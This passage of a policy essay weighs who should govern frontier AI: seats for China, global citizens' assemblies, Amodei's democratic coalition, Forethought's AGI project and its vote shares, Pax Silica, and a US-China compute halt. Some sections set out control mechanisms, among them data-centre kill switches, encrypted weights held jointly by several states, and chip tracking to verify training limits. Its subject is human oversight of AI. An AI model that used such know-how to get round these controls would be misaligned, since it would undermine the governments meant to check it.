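Those who are bound by a rule have a claim on that basis, but it is more limited than a claim based on representing people. A Chinese company that must follow European law should be able to learn the reasons for a decision and challenge it in court, as European companies can. If China's government accepts inspections of its data centres, it can reasonably ask for inspections of American ones on the same terms and for a vote on changes to the procedure. The government's claim rests on fairness between the parties to an agreement, so it does not depend on a popular mandate. It does not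 entitle the government to vote on how democracies regulate their own elections or police.

### Does the power to defeat a rule earn a seat?

Suppose the coalition offers China's government a seat only because a safety agreement would fail without its participation. The coalition has good reasons to make the offer, but it is less clear whether the government has a moral right to the seat.

If the power to wreck an agreement entitled a state to a say in it, a state could acquire rights by becoming more dangerous. Training a larger model or hiding a data centre from inspectors would strengthen its claim, while a peaceful country would weaken its own claim by giving up its most dangerous systems. Rawls rejected this reasoning in *A Theory of Justice*, where he wrote that dividing things according to each side's power to threaten is not a conception of justice. Anthropic and OpenAI could also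 wreck an agreement on frontier AI, but few people would say that this entitles them to votes in an international body.

A treaty does not bind a state that has not agreed to it. A defender of the claim could therefore object that China's government need not threaten anyone. It could decline to join and let its companies go on doing what is legal in China, so the members need its consent as a buyer needs a seller's. International law does work this way, but it gives China's government a right to refuse an agreement, which is different from a right to help write one. If Christiano is right, it does not even have a right to refuse every reasonable limit on a catastrophic risk.

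Yet the offer is more than prudent, because the people whom the agreement would protect have a moral claim to one that works. A negotiator owes it to the hostages to talk to the hostage-taker, even though the hostage-taker has no right to be heard. In the same way, democracies may owe it to people in Ghana, in China and at home to negotiate with Beijing. Beijing receives the offer because it is powerful, but the offer is also part of what these people can expect of any state that could reduce the danger.

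If a government has a seat because an agreement would fail without it, its vote should cover the matters on which it could cause that failure, such as inspections, reporting and limits on training runs. The members could review its seat if its labs fell far behind. They should also avoid rewarding states for building dangerous systems. For instance, they could let a state join the safety talks before it has a frontier lab. Otherwise, a government that wants influence would have a reason to build one first.

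### Substitutes for a government's seat

Rejecting premise 3 means finding a way for people to take part without going through their government. A global citizens' assembly, with members drawn by lot from the whole world, comes closest to the ideal of an equal say.

The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, a citizens' assembly with members from around the world, met from October to December 2021, around the time of the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Its organizers picked 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, and local groups near each place recruited candidates, often in the street. A second lottery chose 100 members who roughly matched the world's population in age, sex, education and views on climate change. They met online for 68 hours, heard from experts and witnesses, and wrote a declaration that called for a right to a clean environment and for laws against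 severe environmental damage. Many members needed an interpreter, and some needed equipment or help with the internet.

The assembly showed that such a group can meet, learn and agree on a text. It had little power, because no government had promised beforehand to adopt or answer its proposals. It would rank near the bottom of the Democracy Levels scale, as the labs' consultations do.

A hundred members is also a very small sample of the world. A lottery weighted by population would give China about 17 of them. If opinion in China were evenly split, a random sample of 17 would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. A country with Ghana's population would have no member about two-thirds of the time. With 1,000 members, the margin for China would fall to about 7 points, and Ghana would be left out less than 2% of the time. But discussion and translation would cost far more.

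China's government could block recruitment for a global assembly on AI or pressure its participants. It has tolerated assemblies at home when they served its purposes. In 2005 the township of Zeguo invited a random sample of residents to rank 30 building projects, and the local government followed their ranking. A global assembly would have less to offer Chinese officials, so its organizers would need to protect participants' identities and disclose any state interference in the selection.

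Exile organizations can speak more freely, but it is hard to know whom they represent. In 1976 the UN General Assembly recognized SWAPO, a liberation movement, as the "sole and authentic" representative of the people of Namibia, which South Africa ruled. When Namibians finally voted in 1989, SWAPO won 57% of the vote, which justified treating it as their main representative but not as their only one. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group with strong support in Washington before the 2003 invasion, won no seats in Iraq's election of December 2005. Tibetans in exile elect their own leader, so he has a mandate from them, though not from Tibetans in Tibet. A coalition could hear such groups as witnesses without giving any of them China's vote.

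Civil society groups have a similar weakness, since nobody elected them, but Tallberg and colleagues write that international NGOs and social movements can make decisions more responsive by giving marginalized people a voice. This works poorly for China, where independent groups need official approval and foreign ones operate under police supervision. It could work better for the many countries whose citizens can organize but whose governments lack the staff to follow AI negotiations.

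Scientific panels can include Chinese researchers without giving their government a vote. The UN's advisory body was partly such a panel. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Secretary-General's office chose them from more than 1,800 nominees, and they consulted over 2,000 people. Member states later adopted several of the panel's ideas in the Global Digital Compact, so the panel had more influence than the climate assembly. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) reports that the UN has since set up new bodies meant to be more inclusive.

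But experts are chosen for their knowledge and don't represent the public. A Chinese computer scientist may estimate a risk better than anyone else, but she has no mandate to accept it on behalf of her neighbours. An expert whose government can end her career is also less free to speak in a "personal capacity".

These bodies would be more useful together. A panel could estimate the risks, an assembly could say which risks people are willing to accept, and exile and civil society groups could point out what both had missed. The coalition's members would still make the decision, but they could commit beforehand to reply publicly to each recommendation within, say, 90 days and to give reasons for every one they reject.

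### Obligations to people without a seat

Tallberg and colleagues separate democracy, which concerns who has power over whom, from justice, which concerns who owes what to whom. People may still have claims of justice against a coalition that cannot give them a say. Goodin similarly suggested in 2007 that if a state can't give a vote to everyone it affects, it should at least compensate those it harms.

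For frontier AI, compensation would need a fund that labs pay into beforehand, since a bankrupt lab could not pay. Compensation cannot help people who have died, so warnings matter more. Members could agree to report dangerous incidents to every government, including undemocratic ones, and to publish enough information for people to protect themselves. For example, if a model finds a flaw in software that Chinese hospitals use, patients there need it fixed regardless of anyone's opinion of the Communist Party.

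Warren points out that people influence decisions in ways other than voting, including public argument, protest and legal standing (the right to bring a complaint). A coalition could let anyone in the world complain to its regulator, in their own language and without their government's permission, about a model that had harmed them. A person in Chengdu would still have no vote on the rules, but she could require the regulator to answer her, which is more than most American or European law offers her now.

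## Building a coalition of democracies

A coalition would need to set up any regulator that answered complaints from Chengdu. No coalition of democracies governs frontier AI yet, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed one, a research organization has drafted a treaty for another, and the United States leads a supply-chain group that already does some of what such a coalition would do.

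### How the coalition is meant to work

The fullest version is in the last part of Amodei's June 2026 essay. Members would:

- share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another, and work together to keep them from adversaries
- adopt compatible safety rules, so that a lab does not face a different test in every country
- spread the economic benefits, for example by coordinating how they approve AI-designed drugs
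- defend one another with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence
- reject AI-powered repression and pass laws against it at home
- help one another through job losses.

Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with democracies that already agree, then admit other states that meet its standards, until ideally it included the whole world. To get there, Amodei would steadily make membership more attractive and staying out less so.

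Roughly, a government will join the coalition when *B − C > O*, where *B* is the benefit of membership, *C* is the burden of complying with the coalition's rules, and *O* is the value of the government's best alternative. Amodei does not use this formula, but under his plan shared chips raise *B*, compatible rules lower *C* for industry, and export controls lower *O*.

Export controls can work because few companies make advanced chips or the machines needed to produce them. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips in the United States, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines in the Netherlands. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A government that wants to train frontier models therefore has only a poor alternative to the coalition's chips.

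A government that only wants cheap AI for its schools and hospitals has a much better alternative to the coalition's chips than a more ambitious state does. Anthropic itself describes a future in which Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because they are inexpensive and good enough. Chips therefore give the coalition more influence over a few ambitious states than over the many poorer ones it would need to become global.

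Denial also depends on every member enforcing it. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If one member tolerates such sales, the others bear the cost of the controls and gain little from them.

The coalition also faces a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. Strict safety tests raise *C*, so some states will stay out unless the benefits rise too. A state that joins only for the chips will be tempted to do the minimum on safety.

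### From the "entente" to 2028

In July 2024 Altman wrote in the Washington Post that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits or authoritarian states would use AI to entrench their power, with "no third option". *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) lists the four things he wanted from a US-led coalition: better security, far more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new bodies to set norms. One of his models for such a body was ICANN, the non-profit that manages internet domain names.

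That October, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and block its adversaries' access to chips. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy (the "carrot"). Eventually, its worst adversaries would find it better to stop competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

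Anthropic's May 2026 paper turns the idea into two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects transformative AI systems to have arrived.

| | Commanding lead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| What the US does now | Closes gaps in chip controls and disrupts distillation | Leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls |
| American lead in 2028 | 12 to 24 months and growing | A few months |
| World market | Runs on American AI, except in a narrow group of autocracies | Chinese AI wins much of it on price |
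| Cybersecurity | Democracies repair their systems first | Chinese military hackers gain access to infrastructure in most countries |
| Who shapes the rules | Democracies | Authoritarian governments |

In the first scenario, a large lead attracts partners to the coalition. They enlarge the market for American AI and the group that sets the norms, and this growth protects the lead.

The paper leaves out some important possibilities. American labs could lead by two years and lose control of a model, or an American government could abuse the lead. In the good scenario, all the frontier labs are in the United States, so people in Japan or Germany would live under "democratic" AI but have no vote over the government with direct authority over it.

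Amodei's June essay is more of a plan for regulation than his 2024 proposal was. Safety testing and limits on domestic repression are now conditions of the coalition, and he no longer calls for scaling quickly. By September he was proposing to slow down. But he still supports denying chips to adversaries and wants democracies to be able to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain repressive.

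### Who gets in

A closed list of members has practical advantages. A small group can agree quickly, and states that already exchange intelligence can be trusted with model weights sooner than other states can. But a closed list gives outsiders no reason to change their behaviour, because they cannot join whatever they do.

Open accession gives states outside the coalition a reason to meet its conditions, provided that the members publish those conditions and cannot keep changing them. How members approve candidates also matters. Sweden applied to NATO in May 2022 but did not join until March 2024, because Türkiye and then Hungary held up its application. If each member of an AI coalition had a similar veto, any of them could demand unrelated favours from a candidate that had met every condition. A two-thirds vote on whether a candidate meets the published conditions would avoid this.

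The members could admit states based on their type of government or their conduct. Requiring elections fits the coalition's claim to democratic authority, but it excludes some states whose cooperation would make everyone safer. A conduct test lets those states qualify by following agreed rules, though the members have to inspect them to check that they comply.

Amodei combines the two, with democracies joining first and well-behaved states later. His conduct test would require members to have safeguards like those he recommends for the United States, which include a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and an end to bulk purchases of citizens' data from brokers. He recommends them because American law lacks them, so the United States, the coalition's most important founder, would initially fail the test. Giving founders a deadline to comply, with a loss of benefits if they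 miss it, would be fairer than exempting them.

A state that passes only the conduct test could still receive chips and join inspections, without a vote on the common rules.

### Forethought's international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a more ambitious coalition, which would build the most powerful AI itself. Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought calls the design tentative and expects many details to be wrong.

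Forethought proposes nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making chips. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out to make Chinese participation more likely. Forethought admits that the list is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to decisions by a single country.

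Other governments and large companies could then join by buying equity and accepting the rules. China could join this way, so the list of founders is closed but later members need not be democracies. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. The project would hire one or more labs to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts because a project far ahead of its competitors could stop and start development without losing its lead.

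States that stayed out of the coalition but respected the training limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing". They could buy access to some models, trade in AI products and share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would get roughly 0.9% of the equity. That is a small reward for giving up its own frontier models, so the coalition would have to rely mainly on the threat of cutting off all AI-related trade to persuade it.

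Forethought wants democracies in charge because it thinks they are more likely than autocracies to reflect on moral questions, compromise and trade. It also thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member fears losing power to the others and will demand checks. Few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, and the median leader of a group is even less likely to want this than a leader picked at random.

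Giving the median leader the deciding vote can greatly reduce the risk of control by a would-be dictator. Suppose that each leader has a 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator, independently of the others. One country alone then runs a 10% risk. With nine equal votes, would-be dictators need at least five of the nine leaders for a majority, which has about a one in a thousand chance of happening. The chances are not actually independent, however, since authoritarian movements spread across borders. The argument also holds only if no single leader can outvote the rest.

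### How to divide the votes

Forethought gives the United States 52% of the equity and, with it, 52% of the votes. The other eight founders get 15% between them. A comparison with two other voting rules shows how much this favours the largest contributor when only the founders vote (the population shares are approximate):

| Rule | United States | Other eight founders together |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | 11% | 89% |
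| Votes by population | 45% | 55% |
| Votes by Forethought's equity shares | 78% | 22% |

One vote per state is the usual rule among sovereign governments and protects small ones, but it gives a New Zealander far more influence than an American. Voting by population comes closest to giving each person an equal say, but it would cause an upheaval if India joined and gained about two-thirds of the votes. Voting by contribution rewards the states that pay and makes it easier to recruit the most powerful state, but it lets a government buy authority over other people.

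Forethought says it chose its numbers for feasibility. The United States could otherwise build AGI alone, so it has to gain from joining. With 52% of the vote, it would win every ordinary decision even if all the others voted against it, so the median argument does not apply to those decisions.

A higher threshold applies to major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what limits to put on the principles it follows. In Forethought's summary, these decisions require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight. But Forethought's draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. The United States could then pass a major decision with about another 15% of the votes from any combination of voters, even if every other founder objected. The requirement for founders'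 approval makes the coalition a check on American power, so a drafter should keep it.

The treaty would also have to specify how to count shares owned by companies, which may buy equity but cannot vote. The draft allows companies to own up to 23% of the equity. If the total excludes their shares, the United States reaches two-thirds by itself once companies own 22%, because its 52% is two-thirds of the remaining 78%.

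Forethought's model is Intelsat, the organization that countries created in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American share began at about 61%, and a permanent agreement in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%. Forethought wants a permanent agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. The precedent offers some hope that a dominant founder will give up votes later. However, control of AGI might give a founder the means to refuse, which Intelsat's satellites did not give the United States. The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat and helped found a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971.

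### When a member backslides

A coalition meant to prevent AI-powered dictatorship has a serious problem if one of its members becomes a dictatorship, because that member already has the AI chips. Neither Amodei's proposal nor Forethought's includes a procedure for suspending a member, and neither does NATO's founding treaty.

Forethought's draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including enforcing the agreements. The members other than the United States together hold at most 48%, so they could never enforce the agreements against it. The usual remedy is to exclude the accused member from the vote, as the European Union does. Two-thirds of the remaining votes would then be enough.

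Forethought relies on hardware instead. Half the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. These controls would be more useful against a powerful member than a vote it could ignore. But a model normally has to be decrypted to run, so a government that seized a working data centre might also get the model. And if any one founder could use the switches alone, even a backsliding member could stop the project.

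Forethought suggests the other democracies form a group first and then negotiate with the United States. Together they could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or start their own project. This would be their best chance to get a suspension rule, since they will have less to bargain with after handing over their chips and money.

### Two groups that already exist

The Council of Europe's AI convention comes closest to a treaty based on democratic values. It requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Council's 46 members negotiated it with the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and states outside Europe may join.

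Two years later the convention was still not in force, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news article. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed, but as of September 2026 only the European Union had ratified. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments improve their reputation somewhat by signing and can put off the obligations.

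Even once in force, the Council of Europe's AI convention would do little about frontier models. It covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, as the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua explains, but governments have more freedom in how they deal with other companies. It doesn't cover national defence. It also doesn't keep undemocratic governments out, since Türkiye and Azerbaijan can join as members of the Council of Europe.

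Pax Silica is closer to the other half of Amodei's plan. This US-led group tries to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres for AI. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) lists the first seven signatories, in December 2025: Australia, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Israel and the United States. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) reports that by August 2026 there were 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity.

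Pax Silica, the US-led group, does not require its members to be democracies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (The National, 2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, calling the group a "coalition of capabilities". He was also in early talks with Saudi Arabia at the time. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) lists Kazakhstan as a member. Taiwan, a liberal democracy that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, takes part but has not signed (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

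On 15 November, ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. V-Dem classifies four of the ten, India, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates, as autocracies. The declaration refers to "aligned partners" and never uses the word "democracy". It defines the technologies and infrastructure that members should protect and proposes five working groups. Participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by WAM, the Emirates' state news agency.

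The coalition's membership reflects what AI needs. The countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines happen to be democracies, so a group concerned only with chips could also be democratic. But AI also needs cheap energy, capital and minerals, and some of the states that have them are monarchies or effectively one-party states.

Pax Silica also leaves out most of Amodei's conditions. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the statement on AI opportunity commits signatories to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Helberg says governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". One of the new working groups will cover security and resilience, but members do not have to test models for dangerous capabilities or stop using AI to monitor dissidents.

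Membership in Pax Silica also does not commit states very firmly. The European Commission has confirmed that the founding declaration is not legally binding, according to Global Times' *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, which cites Euronews. Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization that China set up. Since they can have both, *O* is not what they would give up by joining.

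| | Legal status | Who can join | Undemocratic members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition | Proposal | Democracies first, then states that meet its standards | Possible later |
| Forethought's project | Proposal with a draft treaty | Nine named founders, then buyers of equity | Possible, including China |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, not in force in September 2026 | Council members and other states | Possible |
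| Pax Silica | Non-binding declaration | States useful to the supply chain | Yes, including Qatar and the Emirates |

Citizens of member states had little say in Pax Silica. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reports mass protests in the Philippines, a member since April, against a proposed technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. The protests are a reminder that a government can join a coalition without consulting the people who will live near its factories, though they do not prove that most Filipinos oppose the hub.

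### A race that nobody wins

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark attacked the entente soon after Amodei proposed it. He argues that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that both sides lose a "suicide race" if either crosses the finish line. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because labs are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He also argues that if democracies race, China will too, and both will neglect safety.

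Tegmark proposes "tool AI" instead, meaning systems that people can control and use for specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for its own benefit, as countries do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell any tool that met them, but could not develop AGI until they had shown with numbers that it was safe. He compares this requirement to the one for nuclear reactors, for which regulators require a meltdown risk below 0.0001% a year.

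The case for racing depends on the chance that racing ends in loss of control (*r*) and the chance that holding back leads to lasting authoritarian rule (*a*). If the two outcomes are equally bad, and winning the race would prevent the second, racing makes sense only when *r* is smaller than *a*. One reader who replied to Tegmark guessed that Amodei puts *r* at 5–25% and *a* at 50–75%. Tegmark thinks *r* is far higher if labs simply continue to scale quickly. Tegmark and Amodei could accept the same reasoning and still recommend opposite policies if their estimates differ this much.

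The comparison treats *r* as fixed, but a coalition can lower it. Requiring tests and letting governments block unsafe releases would help, and Amodei's June 2026 essay proposes both. This partly answers Tegmark, but the coalition would still be trying to stay ahead, and members under pressure might waive the tests when they mattered most.

Regulators would struggle to separate tool AI from early AGI, because the same general-purpose model can answer a doctor's questions and help design its successor. Tegmark expects the United States and China, once both have standards, to cooperate in "strong-arming the rest of the world" into adopting them. That might be effective, but two governments would be imposing rules on everyone else, and China's government has no democratic mandate even at home.

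### When defence looks like attack

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described the security dilemma, in which a state that arms itself for protection frightens its neighbours into arming too, and everyone ends up less safe. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the danger is greatest when attack is easier than defence and states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

AI makes defence hard to distinguish from attack, and it gives attackers an advantage. A model that finds flaws in software can help to repair a power grid or to shut one down, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have not repaired. Amodei's mutual defence would include AI-powered drones, and a Chinese general would have no way to know that the coalition would use them only in response to an attack.

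*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Science and Technology Daily, calls Pax Silica an "exclusive small circle" and accuses its members of blockading the AI supply chain. The US State Department had said at the launch that the group was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. Both statements serve their governments' interests. But if members of such a group deny chips to China, they cannot expect its leaders to accept that the policy isn't aimed at them.

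Defenders of the coalition can reply that the dilemma assumes each side wants only to be safe. If China's government would use a lead in AI to seize Taiwan, restraint by democracies might encourage it to do so. But this claim about Chinese foreign policy does not follow from China being an autocracy. Some autocracies repress their own people but leave their neighbours alone, and some democracies start wars. A coalition that wants to justify military preparations should therefore cite threats against other countries rather than the absence of elections.

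Members can also choose measures that frighten outsiders less. Repairs to widely used software protect everyone, including people in China, and cannot be used to invade another country. Members could also say what China would have to do for them to relax the chip controls. Amodei's route into the coalition offers this in principle, but its conditions include giving up AI-powered repression. Chinese leaders may see that as a demand to give up power, especially since he wrote of promoting democracy in his 2024 proposal. They would more readily accept controls that eased in return for inspections and limits on dangerous training runs. A serious drawback is that some of the chips would then help the government monitor its own citizens.

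### Rules for people who did not help write them

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) makes two objections to Amodei's June essay. First, the coalition could not verify what happens outside its borders, where some of the risk will be. Second, excluding people who will have to live with the coalition's rules weakens its claim to authority, which rests on being democratic. Ryan observes that the essay mentions developing countries only as recipients of benefits, although their hospitals and computer networks are among the most exposed to biological and cyber attacks.

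Ryan would start a process in the UN General Assembly on verifying frontier AI and give the most exposed states a central role in setting test standards. Negotiators would draw on experience from arms control, and a body with a broader membership than any coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The precedents are the Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which included rivals as well as friends.

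The objection about legitimacy is partly right. A coalition does not need outsiders' permission to restrict its own labs. But its members also want to decide which countries may have advanced chips and on what terms. Those decisions are meant to affect outsiders, so approval from the members' own voters is not enough to justify them.

Ryan's alternative would be more inclusive but not fully democratic, because unelected governments have the same vote in the General Assembly as elected ones. Forethought makes a similar comparison and concludes that a UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but would be less feasible and involve more concessions to authoritarian states.

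The nuclear precedent is also less inclusive than it sounds. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring the weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of it together during the Cold War, which supports Ryan's point that rivals can write rules before they trust each other. Ryan concedes that verification is hard in biology, where the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement in 2001 after years of negotiation, but takes this as a reason to begin early.

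A coalition could adopt much of this without waiting for the UN. Ghana's health ministry could help decide which biological risks the tests cover, even if Ghana made no chips and had no AI lab to regulate. Members would lose little control by agreeing to this, and they would learn how a biological attack would affect a hospital with few spare beds.

### Whose business it helps

Altman and Amodei both describe a contest between democracies and authoritarian states, but each proposes a remedy that suits his company. Altman wants more data centres and wants American AI to reach friendly countries first, and The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* points out that these countries are also OpenAI's market. Amodei wants chips to be scarce and a few accountable labs to be at the frontier, which would protect a cautious company that is hard to copy.

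Anthropic's good scenario for 2028 is open to the same criticism. In it, worldwide use of American AI has "skyrocketed", and Chinese companies sell to few countries outside a small group of autocracies. Unless the customers' governments had some control over the AI being bought, this would mainly be a victory for the sellers, not for democratic governments. The paper also urges Washington to promote exports of American AI, while Amodei's essay a month later criticizes the habit of treating AI as an instrument of trade policy.

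Some of the proposals would cost Anthropic money. These include compulsory tests and a government power to block releases, which Amodei's coalition would apply in every member state. A government considering the plan could therefore ask whether the labs still support it when the profitable parts are separated from the expensive ones. For example, it could agree to share chips only with members that had already passed the safety laws.

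The coalition could also let members join without having to buy American models. Members that receive chips should be free to train their own models under the common rules, or to rent computing power to a competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic. A coalition with labs in several democracies would be harder for any one company or government to control, although it would also have more labs to inspect.

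## Making AI rules together with China

A coalition of democracies, however large, cannot inspect a data centre in Inner Mongolia unless China's government allows it. An agreement with that government could cover the labs that a coalition leaves out, but it would also give a say in the rules to officials whom Chinese citizens cannot remove from office.

Governments, labs and researchers have put forward four designs. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate among themselves and then negotiate with authoritarian governments. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have drafted an agreement led by the United States and China. OpenAI has backed a US-led body with China as a member. The United Nations and China's government have each set up bodies that accept states with any political system.

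| Design | Who sits | What they decide | How they check compliance | Where democratic legitimacy comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tracks | Democracies and their labs; China's government in later talks | Safety standards and limits on pace, then a deal on shared dangers | Evaluators inside labs, plus verification of any deal with China | Elected governments on one side of the table |
| US–China core | Two governments at first, others by invitation | Caps on training and on some research | Chip tracking, monitored data centres, interviews, intelligence | American voters, and voters in other democracies that join |
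| US-led body with China | Leading AI states | Test standards, shared warnings, policy on risky releases | No method reported | Voters in the democratic members |
| Universal bodies | All UN members, or all states that join | Scientific assessments and recommendations | No inspections at the UN bodies | Elected governments among the members |

### Democracies first, China second

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators employee-like access. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress. The United States and other democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

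The labs need help from governments to coordinate, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. Amodei says only that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Congress could exempt safety agreements by statute, and debating the exemption would give elected representatives a say in agreements the companies would otherwise make among themselves.

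Amodei attaches conditions to coordinating with China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he does not want a slowdown to let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He supports limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorized distillation. In November he summarized this step as coordination between the United States and China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". His September version also included other democratic governments. If he left them out deliberately, Japanese and German voters would have no representative in the talks that matter most to them.

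If the democracies negotiate first, they can agree on strict tests before Chinese officials have a chance to weaken them. But those officials would then receive a finished text written by their competitors, along with chip controls that they could not bargain away, so they would need some other reason to sign. The best one is that American labs would slow down too, which would matter a lot to Chinese leaders if they fear an American accident or breakthrough.

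### How China has responded

Chinese officials object to a club of democracies more than to talks about safety. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, about Pax Silica, the supply-chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She replied that AI is the common wealth of all humanity, and that nobody should draw ideological lines in the field or form closed, exclusive circles, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). She was not discussing Amodei's essay, but her objection would also apply to the middle step of his plan, in which a group limited to democracies writes its standards before inviting anyone else.

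Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the party-run newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". This is a reasonable description of the plan's second step but unfair to the third, which is about including China. Alberto also says that Xi called the plan a "Cold War playbook", but he gives no source, so this is weak evidence of what Xi thinks.

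Xi's published remarks are more encouraging. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for more communication and coordination between China and the US to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued rules restricting remote access to some advanced chips and servers. Chinese labs had been getting much of their computing power through remote access, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules. So both governments are willing to discuss safety while they dispute chip restrictions, though limits on AI are hard to verify without also discussing chips.

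### A halt led by the United States and China

In the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that eventually covers the world. It would stop labs from building superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to do it safely. They think learning how could take decades. They want a global coalition because they estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause might last a couple of years if other countries ignored it.

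The draft limits how much computation a lab may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a lab needs approval and the coalition monitors the run.
- Below 10²², a lab needs no permission.

People could go on using existing models, but the limit on training computation is low by current standards. According to Scher and colleagues, training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the limit allows, and training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. Both governments would be forbidding their labs to train models with as much computation as they had already used by 2025.

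Checking these limits depends on tracking chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized ones. Intelligence agencies and police would first find existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Governments would gather the chips in monitored facilities and track new ones from the few factories that make them. Monitors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

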